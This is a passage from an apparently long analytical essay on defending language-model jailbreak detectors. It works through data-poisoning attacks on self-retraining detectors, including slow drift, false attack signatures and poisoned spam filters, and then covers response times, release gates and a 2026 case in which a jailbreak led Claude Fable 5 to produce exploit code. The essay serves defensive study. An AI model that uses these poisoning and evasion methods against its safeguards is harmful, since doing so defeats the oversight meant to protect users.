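- Making it learn a false sign of attack. The attacker puts the same needless phrase in every jailbreak. Once the detector relies on the phrase, the attacker leaves it out.

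The first two aims match a distinction in the taxonomy that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues set out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). An *integrity* attack lets harmful inputs through, and an *availability* attack makes the system reject harmless ones. A false sign also lets attacks through, but it can work even if every label in the training data is correct.

### Moving the normal range one point at a time

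The first aim is easiest to analyse for a detector that starts with *n* normal points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance *r* of their mean. The detector adds each accepted point to its data and recalculates the mean, which is a simple form of self-labelling.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target input well outside this range. If the attacker sends it straight away, the detector rejects it and isn't retrained on it. The attacker instead sends points just inside the edge of the range, on the side nearest the target.

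If the detector keeps all its data, it has *n + i* points after the attacker's *i*-th one. That point lies at a distance *r* from the current mean, so it moves the mean by *r/(n + i)*. After *i* points, the total movement is

*r [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r ln((n + i)/n)*

To move the mean by *D* radii, the attacker needs the logarithm to equal *D*, which takes about

*i = n(eᴰ − 1)*

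points. The cost grows exponentially because each new point counts for less as the data accumulate.

Now suppose the detector keeps a fixed window of *n* points, so that something old drops out whenever a new point comes in. If each attack point moves the mean by *r/n*, the attacker needs only

*i = nD*

points. The table shows the difference for *n* = 1,000.

| Distance the mean has to move | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed with a window of 1,000 |
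|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Nelson and Joseph published the exponential result in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave their own proof and showed that the protection disappears with a fixed window. The linear formula is exact if the detector removes one copy of the current mean for each new point it adds, and holds on average if it removes a random old point. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that preserves variety by replacing the old point most similar to the new one. The mean still moved at a steady rate, and with 100 features it moved faster than under the simple window rule.

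*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* extends this kind of analysis to other detectors. It estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples that would defeat three common methods and checks the estimates on standard datasets.

The 0.18 in the table comes from real attacks. Kloft and Laskov used web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute to measure how far 20 known exploits lay outside the normal range. The farthest was about 0.18 radii beyond the edge, a distance at which keeping all the data gives almost no extra protection. In another test, an attacker who controlled all the data a detector learned from needed to replace only 2% to 35% of its 250 training points.

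### How much traffic the attacker needs

These calculations assume that every new point comes from the attacker. In practice, other people are using the system too, and their inputs pull the mean back. Suppose a share *v* of the new points comes from the attacker. Once the mean has moved *D* radii, each attack point pushes it another 1/*n* of a radius forward, and an honest point pulls it back by *D/n* on average. The movement stops when the two balance:

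*v = (1 − v)D, so D = v/(1 − v)*

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it 3 radii would take 75% of the traffic.

For the 20 web exploits, the formula gives the minimum share of traffic the attacker must send as 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, simulated an attack using the exploit with the highest minimum. The attack succeeded when the attacker sent 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

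The attacker's share of the training data is what counts, and it can be much larger than their share of the traffic. For a chatbot company that receives a million prompts a day, 15% of the traffic would be 150,000 prompts. But suppose the company trains only on prompts that the detector is unsure about, and ordinary users supply 10,000 of these a day. An attacker who writes 2,000 more such prompts would supply 17% of the training data with only 0.2% of the traffic.

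The limit also assumes that honest traffic stays centred in the same place and that the detector accepts all of it. If the mean moves far enough, the detector starts to reject honest inputs, and those inputs no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose stopping the updates when the false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold. Their detector normally rejected 0.1% of honest requests, and they found a threshold of 0.5% workable.

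A harmless change in what users do also raises false alarms, so the rule could stop the detector from learning just when it needs to adapt. An attacker might set off false alarms on purpose to keep an outdated detector in use.

### Forgetting helps both sides

A detector discards old data so that it can keep up with drift. Suppose a chatbot's users start asking about something new, and the detector accepts their prompts. After 1,000 of these prompts, a detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 has fully adjusted, while one that has accumulated 100,000 has moved only about 1% of the way.

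The attacker benefits in the same way when the detector forgets old points. With a window of 10,000 points instead of 1,000, the attacker needs 30,000 points instead of 3,000 to move the mean 3 radii, but the detector also adapts to legitimate changes in the data ten times more slowly. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. No window size removes this trade-off, because the detector gives a new point the same weight whoever sent it.

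The conflict is less severe for a detector trained on labelled examples of both attacks and harmless prompts, because the old labels stay valid despite drift and the company can keep them. It worsens again if the company deletes old prompts for privacy reasons, or gives recent prompts extra weight so that the detector learns new attacks faster.

### Poisoning a network monitor

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this kind of poisoning in a more complex detector, which monitors traffic across a whole backbone network. The detector uses *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in normal traffic, and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them.

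Suppose an attacker plans to flood one route through the network. Before the attack, they add fluctuating junk traffic, called *chaff*, to that route. When the detector retrains, it learns that large swings on this route are normal, so the later flood stands out less.

The group's experiments used data from Abilene, a research network in the United States. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker increased traffic on the links along the chosen route by an average of 4%, the miss rate doubled. An increase of 10% raised it to 24%.

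The attacker could also start with a little chaff and add more over several rounds of retraining, which the researchers called a "Boiling Frog" attack. Each round made the next increase look less unusual, as in the moving-mean example. The attack needed much less chaff and took only moderately longer.

### Making a filter block harmless email

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, to make it block legitimate email. They could choose the text of the attack emails but not the headers, and they assumed that the filter's owner would correctly label every attack email as spam.

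SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email:

*P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))*

*N_S* and *N_H* are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and *N_S(w)* and *N_H(w)* are the numbers that contain the word *w*. The filter then adjusts the scores of rare words and combines the most informative scores to classify the email as spam, legitimate or unsure.

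Suppose the training data contain 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 100 of the legitimate emails and 20 of the spam emails. Its spam score is 20/120, or 0.17, so it counts as a sign of legitimate email. The attacker then sends 101 spam emails containing the word. Its score rises to 0.54, which makes it slightly suspicious.

An attacker can make a spam filter treat most common words as signs of spam by pasting a dictionary into each attack email. Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of real email, using a list of 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. When attack emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

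The attack emails made up only 2% of the training set by number but contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together, so a limit on length would make the attack harder. The researchers suggest that attackers could adapt to such a limit, but they did not test this.

A narrower attack targets a single future email. For example, a company competing for a contract could send spam containing a rival's name and products, so that the filter learns to block the rival's bid. When the attacker sent 300 emails and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 emails tested.

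Nelson and colleagues also tried letting the filter adjust its thresholds to the training data. The filter then never labelled legitimate email as spam under the dictionary attack, but it labelled almost all real spam "unsure", even when attack emails were only 1% of the data. The owner would have had to sort most of the spam by hand.

### A sign of attack that disappears

Correct labels also failed to protect Polygraph, which automatically writes rules for blocking computer worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another). One version collects samples of a worm, finds every string of bytes that all the samples share, and blocks any message that contains all of those strings. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how a worm's author could exploit this rule.

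The attacker adds 400 needless strings to every copy of the worm. Polygraph's first rule requires all 400, along with the strings the worm needs. The attacker then releases copies with one needless string missing, which the rule doesn't match. When Polygraph finds such a copy, it removes that string from the rule, and the attacker drops another. The worm can get past 400 versions of the rule this way.

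Newsome and colleagues calculated the damage for a worm that contacts internet addresses at random. They assumed a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 monitored addresses. Between one sighting of the worm at a monitored address and the next, each vulnerable machine has about a one in 1,000 chance of infection. If the rule fails until the system has seen *s* samples, the expected number of infected machines is

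*1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999ˢ)*

The needless strings raise the number of samples Polygraph needs from about five to 400, and the number of machines the worm infects in the meantime from 4,990 to about 330,000. The model assumes that every label is correct and that each new rule reaches every machine instantly, both of which favour the defender.

The worm's author doesn't have to watch for updates. Each copy can contain a random selection of the strings the worm doesn't need. The samples always share some of these by chance, so the rule requires strings that other copies lack and misses those copies. This version of the attack infected about 305,000 machines in the model.

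Another version of Polygraph adds up evidence from many strings and doesn't require all of them. Attackers could not evade it by dropping an unneeded string from the worm, because it set its threshold using harmless traffic, where such strings did not appear. Newsome and colleagues attacked it instead with strings that do appear together in a small share of legitimate messages. The system then has to either block those messages or let the worm through.

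A jailbreak could carry a false sign in the same way. Suppose someone posts jailbreak prompts that all contain the phrase "for the lighthouse committee", which does nothing to make the jailbreak work. A detector trained on these prompts may rely on the phrase. Generating variants may not help if the language model that writes them copies the phrase into every one. A design like MalSets would not help, because the attacker evades the detector by leaving the phrase out.

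The defender can find out which parts of an attack matter by testing what each part does. Newsome and colleagues recommend running the vulnerable program and observing which parts of the worm's message take control of it. A chatbot company could remove phrases from a jailbreak one at a time and check whether it still works. Each test requires another run of the model, and the company may have to remove several phrases together if any one of them is enough to make the jailbreak work.

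### Defences and what they cost

*Robust statistics* limit the effect of extreme values. Suppose a detector has 900 normal values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker adds 100 values of 10. The mean rises from 0.5 to 1.45, but the median rises only to about 0.56. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that, for the network monitor, a detector built on robust statistics resists poisoning better and raises fewer false alarms.

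However, a robust detector cannot distinguish a malicious minority from one that is merely unusual. If 10% of a chatbot's users start writing in a new language, their prompts may have as little influence on the detector as the attacker's 100 values. The method also protects much less against an attacker who supplies a large share of the data and stays near the normal range.

A company can also limit how much any one source contributes. If it trains on at most five prompts a day from each account, an attacker who wants 150,000 prompts in one day's data needs 30,000 accounts. That is expensive but perhaps possible, given how many accounts OpenAI acts against for unauthorised distillation. The limit also gives less weight to heavy users, and the company has to record who sent each training example.

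Another defence is to test the effect of new data before accepting it. Nelson and colleagues tried this on individual emails. They trained a small spam filter on 20 emails, with and without the new one, compared its performance on 50 others, and repeated the test with five different samples. Each dictionary attack email made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate emails on average, while ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

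This test failed against the narrower attack, because the email that the attacker wanted to block was not among the 50 in the test. A release gate that relies on a fixed test set can miss an attack for the same reason. Testing each new example this way also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to retrain a filter several times. That is feasible with 20 emails but not with a language-model detector that takes hours to train. A company could test a whole batch at once, but a small amount of poison might then go unnoticed among thousands of useful examples.

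Trusted data can limit how far the detector moves, even if the attacker controls everything else. In the moving-mean example, suppose a fixed set of checked examples always makes up a share *w* of the average. Attack points can lie at most one radius beyond the current mean, so the mean stops moving at

*D = (1 − w)/w*

If the trusted share is 80%, the attacker can never move the mean by more than 0.25 radii. But if honest users' inputs shift by one radius, the mean moves by only 0.2 radii, so the company has to keep checking recent examples and adding them to the trusted set.

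Old data can be corrupted too. Polygraph took its sample of harmless messages from older traffic so that the sample would not contain a newly released worm. Newsome and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can send misleading but harmless messages well before having a worm to release, then wait for them to enter the sample.

Finally, the company can get labels from a source other than the detector. If an analyst recognises a borderline prompt as an attack, the attacker's poison becomes useful training data. This works well against attempts to make attacks look normal, but checking every prompt would cost far too much. It gives much less protection against the other two aims. An analyst would have given the dictionary emails and worm samples the same labels as the researchers did, because they really were spam and worms.

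### Drift that someone has planned

The detector in JailbreaksOverTime, retrained on its own labels, kept up with months of changing jailbreaks. But those jailbreaks did not change in response to the detector's mistakes, so the result does not show that self-labelling is safe against an attacker who changes the data equally slowly.

An attacker can shift a detector's moving mean much further by placing every point in the same direction than by scattering them at random. Suppose a detector with a window of 1,000 accepts 3,000 new points, each at the edge of its range, so that each point moves the mean by 1/1,000 of the radius. If the points lie in random directions, their effects mostly cancel out, and the mean typically moves about √3,000/1,000, or 0.055 radii. If they all lie in the same direction, the mean moves 3 radii.

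Natural drift can have a direction too, but it has no particular reason to head towards an attack that the detector currently blocks.

When a jailbreak detector labels its own training data, attackers who adapt similarly differ from people who copy jailbreaks from a forum. The people who copy submit some variants that the detector catches and some that it misses. An attacker who adapts can try variants privately, or from accounts that the company doesn't use for training, and then submit only the ones that get through. The detector then mislabels all of the attacker's prompts, even if it labels 99% of everyone else's correctly.

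Checking each update against the previous version may not reveal a gradual shift, because 3 radii spread over a year is less than 0.06 radii a week. The company should also use trusted examples to compare each version with a much older one, and investigate any kind of attack whose score keeps falling.

Researchers could test self-labelling against deliberate drift by choosing a jailbreak that the detector blocks and letting an attacker add a fixed number of prompts to the traffic each week. After each update, they would check whether the jailbreak gets through. They would also retrain a second copy of the detector on the same traffic without the attacker's prompts, since ordinary drift might weaken the detector too. Repeating the test with the attacker supplying 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the training data would show how much of the data an attacker must supply to get the jailbreak through.

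## How fast an update can be found, tested and released

Checking new training data for poison takes time, and meanwhile attackers can keep using any jailbreak that works. Premise 4 requires a fix before the attack has done much harm and before the attacker has moved on. In that time, the company must notice the attack, label examples, train and test a new version, and release it.

### What each hour costs

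Suppose a new jailbreak appears on a forum. People make 200 attempts an hour with it and 40% of them succeed, so it works 80 times an hour until the company releases a fix.

| Step | Hours | Successful attacks in that time | Attacks prevented by halving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 12 | 960 | 480 |
| Labelling | 6 | 480 | 240 |
| Training and testing | 10 | 800 | 400 |
| Release | 4 | 320 | 160 |
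| Total | 32 | 2,560 | |

Saving an hour on any step gets the fix out an hour sooner. Here, the most time can be saved on noticing the problem, but only because that step takes the longest.

The hourly rate of attempts probably won't stay constant. If it starts at 20 an hour and doubles every 8 hours, the jailbreak succeeds about 1,390 times in 32 hours. Halving the time to notice it then prevents about 600 of those successes, or 43%, compared with 19% at a constant rate, because attempts are most frequent in the last hours before the fix.

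If everyone abandons the jailbreak after 24 hours, a fix at hour 32 prevents no successes. Halving the time to notice the jailbreak moves the fix up to hour 26, which is still too late. If the company also halves the time for training and testing, the fix arrives at hour 21 and prevents 240 successes.

The company can also act before the new detector is ready. Suppose it adds a text pattern at hour 18, as soon as it has labelled the examples, and the pattern stops 70% of attempts for the remaining 14 hours. That prevents 784 successful attempts, which is more than the company would prevent by halving the time any single step takes.

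The time it takes to notice an attack depends on how many people use it. A monitor that recognises one successful attack in 1,000 would need about 12 hours, on average, to find the forum jailbreak. The same monitor would need about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to find a jailbreak that one person keeps private and uses successfully once an hour.

Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons why a company might notice sooner. Most people who discover jailbreaks may be well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users, so ordinary monitoring and rewards for reporting jailbreaks would reveal the dangerous methods too. Attackers may also test a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the chatbot swear, before asking for anything dangerous. A careful attacker would avoid giving this warning.

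### Shortening the work of analysts

Rivas and colleagues designed their automatic system for updating intrusion detectors partly to reduce the delay that human analysis adds. In their example, disguised packets get past a financial company's detector one afternoon. Analysts label the packets as malicious only hours later, after investigating a spike in failed transactions. By then, an attack has often already succeeded.

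They report that their program raised accuracy by up to 30% with two or three updates of 25 to 30 packets each. At a minute per packet, an analyst could label them all in at most 1.5 hours. In the forum example, cutting the labelling time from 6 hours to 1.5 would prevent 360 successes.

However, people still have to supply the labels, and somebody has to suspect an attack before asking for them. Most of the delay in the financial example came before the analysts looked at any packets. The experiment also counted updates and packets, not hours, so it doesn't show how much time the program would save at a real company.

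The benefit also varied when the attackers trained again on the updated detector. On one dataset, attackers cut accuracy to 64–69% before the defender's updates, but only to 76–78% afterwards. On the second dataset, the updates did not help. Accuracy under attack went from 68–70% to 66–68%, and the detector's accuracy before each attack fell from 93–98% to 80–86%. Updating faster helps little if the attacker can undo the update, or if the update makes the detector less accurate when it is not under attack.

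### When one success is too many

Peng and colleagues point out that fast repair works better against attacks that need many exchanges with the jailbroken system than against those that can do their damage in one or a few. In the forum example, the first success comes, on average, 45 seconds after people start using the jailbreak, which is too soon for any retraining loop to respond. If a single answer could cause a catastrophe, retraining would come too late to prevent the first one and could only help prevent a second.

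One person who makes an attempt every hour, with the same 40% success rate, gets about 13 answers in the 32 hours before the fix arrives. If their project needs 50, they have about a quarter of what they need. At ten attempts an hour, they would have all 50 in less than 13 hours. Fast repair therefore works best when something slows the attacker down, such as a limit on attempts or laboratory work between questions. Even then, the person keeps the first 13 answers and can look for another jailbreak to get the rest.

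The main reply to this objection is that rapid response can be one layer among several. Peng and colleagues warn only against relying on it alone when the stakes are high, and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards use it alongside other layers. If other safeguards had already reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 2%, the same 32-hour delay would allow 128 successes instead of 2,560. But where one success could be catastrophic, 128 is still far too many, so most of the protection has to come from safeguards that act before the user receives an answer.

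### Testing before release

An update rushed out without testing can block thousands of honest users or reopen an old vulnerability. Before release, a new version must normally still catch a fixed set of old attacks and keep false positives within a set limit.

SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, gives a practitioner's account of such a gate. Because real attacks arrive rarely and unpredictably, Bolloju's team runs automated attackers against the live detector. It then retrains the detector on verified attacks that got through and on legitimate prompts that the detector wrongly blocked. The team releases a new version only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives within a set limit.

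This can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, so the time to notice no longer matters for that weakness. It also creates more work, because the automated attackers report many failures that aren't real, and the team has to sort through them. The abstract gives no figures for how long a round takes or how often a new version fails the gate.

The gate needs enough test prompts to detect a problem. Suppose the limit on false positives is 0.1% and the company tests 1,000 harmless prompts, allowing one false alarm. A version with a true false-positive rate of 0.3%, three times the limit, would pass about one time in five. With 10,000 prompts and ten false alarms allowed, it would almost never pass. The larger test adds little delay if the company prepares the prompts in advance, because running 10,000 of them through a small detector takes little time.

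Stored prompts can't cover everything users do, so the company can next try the new version on part of its traffic. If a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 10% of accounts get the new detector, it checks about 4,200 prompts an hour. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly block about 4 of them an hour, and at 0.3% about 12. A few hours of comparison with the other accounts should reveal a difference that large. But during a four-hour trial, the old detector still checks 90% of the attempts, and the forum jailbreak succeeds another 288 times.

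The company should divide the traffic by account. If each prompt had a separate 10% chance of going to the new detector, an attacker whose prompt failed could send it again. Another option is to run the new detector silently on all traffic while the old one makes the decisions. This reveals false alarms without inconveniencing anyone, but the new detector stops no attacks until the trial ends.

The company should keep the old version ready in case the new one causes trouble. Going back to the old version restores the weakness that the update fixed, so the company should keep a temporary block, such as the text pattern, in place until a replacement has passed the gate.

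### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A public case from June 2026 shows what a fix can involve when a government takes a reported jailbreak seriously. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

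Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic received the order on the evening of Friday 12 June. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This stopped the jailbreak at once, but also all legitimate use.

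Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Before restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved detector to block the behaviour in Amazon's report (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic describes no retraining of Fable 5 itself, which would probably have taken much longer. The detector blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

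The 19 days include the time Anthropic spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so they don't measure how fast Anthropic can retrain a detector. It doesn't say how long the training and testing took.

It is also unclear how much harm the jailbreak could have done. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these findings are right, each successful jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, and Anthropic could probably have left the model running while it trained the new detector. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government gave no reasons in its letter to weigh against it.

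### Harmless requests blocked by the fix

Anthropic said the new detector would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had complained about the model's restrictions before the suspension.

Some of this blocking was deliberate. Anthropic sets its detectors to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the detector then gets answers to requests inside the margin, not to dangerous ones. Even before the suspension, Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any of the company's earlier models.

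A company can release a system sooner by setting a wide margin and narrowing it later. Anthropic did this with a separate detector for biology, which blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company corrected this over several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the detector, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

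Cybersecurity users had to wait until Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some of them could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's and blocked some harmless uses.

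Some of the improvement may come from allowing requests that used to trigger an intervention, rather than from better detection, because Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A common scale could save time in deciding whether a report needs an emergency response. The draft that Anthropic published scores four things:

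- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. Based on Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would probably have received that rating. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let attackers find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but one that helps them find it today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it.

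The draft also allows a higher rating when a company has no quick way to fix a jailbreak. This makes sense because a moderately harmful attack that takes a month to stop can do more damage than a worse one stopped in an hour.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but sets no deadline for finishing the work. It also promises to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, which could help it notice reported jailbreaks sooner, but not those that nobody reports.

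### Comparing published response times

The response times that developers have published measure different parts of the process:

| Update | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | 0.6 seconds | One automatic update, with no check that the prompt was an attack |
| Sangfor's guardrail | 16 to 24 hours | One round of retraining, after the company has found the threat |
| Anthropic's 2025 safeguards | Days to weeks, as a target | Retraining detectors after someone has found a jailbreak |
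| Fable 5's cybersecurity detector | 19 days | From suspension to return, including the government's review |
| Fable 5's biology detector | Several weeks | Rewriting the rules, retraining and checking |

None of these times is measured from the first successful attack. If the company in the forum example measured its response time from when it noticed the jailbreak, it would report 20 hours and leave out the 12 hours before that, in which the jailbreak succeeded 960 times.

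A company that keeps records of past conversations can search them for the first use of a newly discovered jailbreak and measure its response time from that date. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could research and mitigate jailbreaks. Thirty days of records would be enough to find the start of the forum attack, but not the start of a private attack that had gone unnoticed for six weeks.
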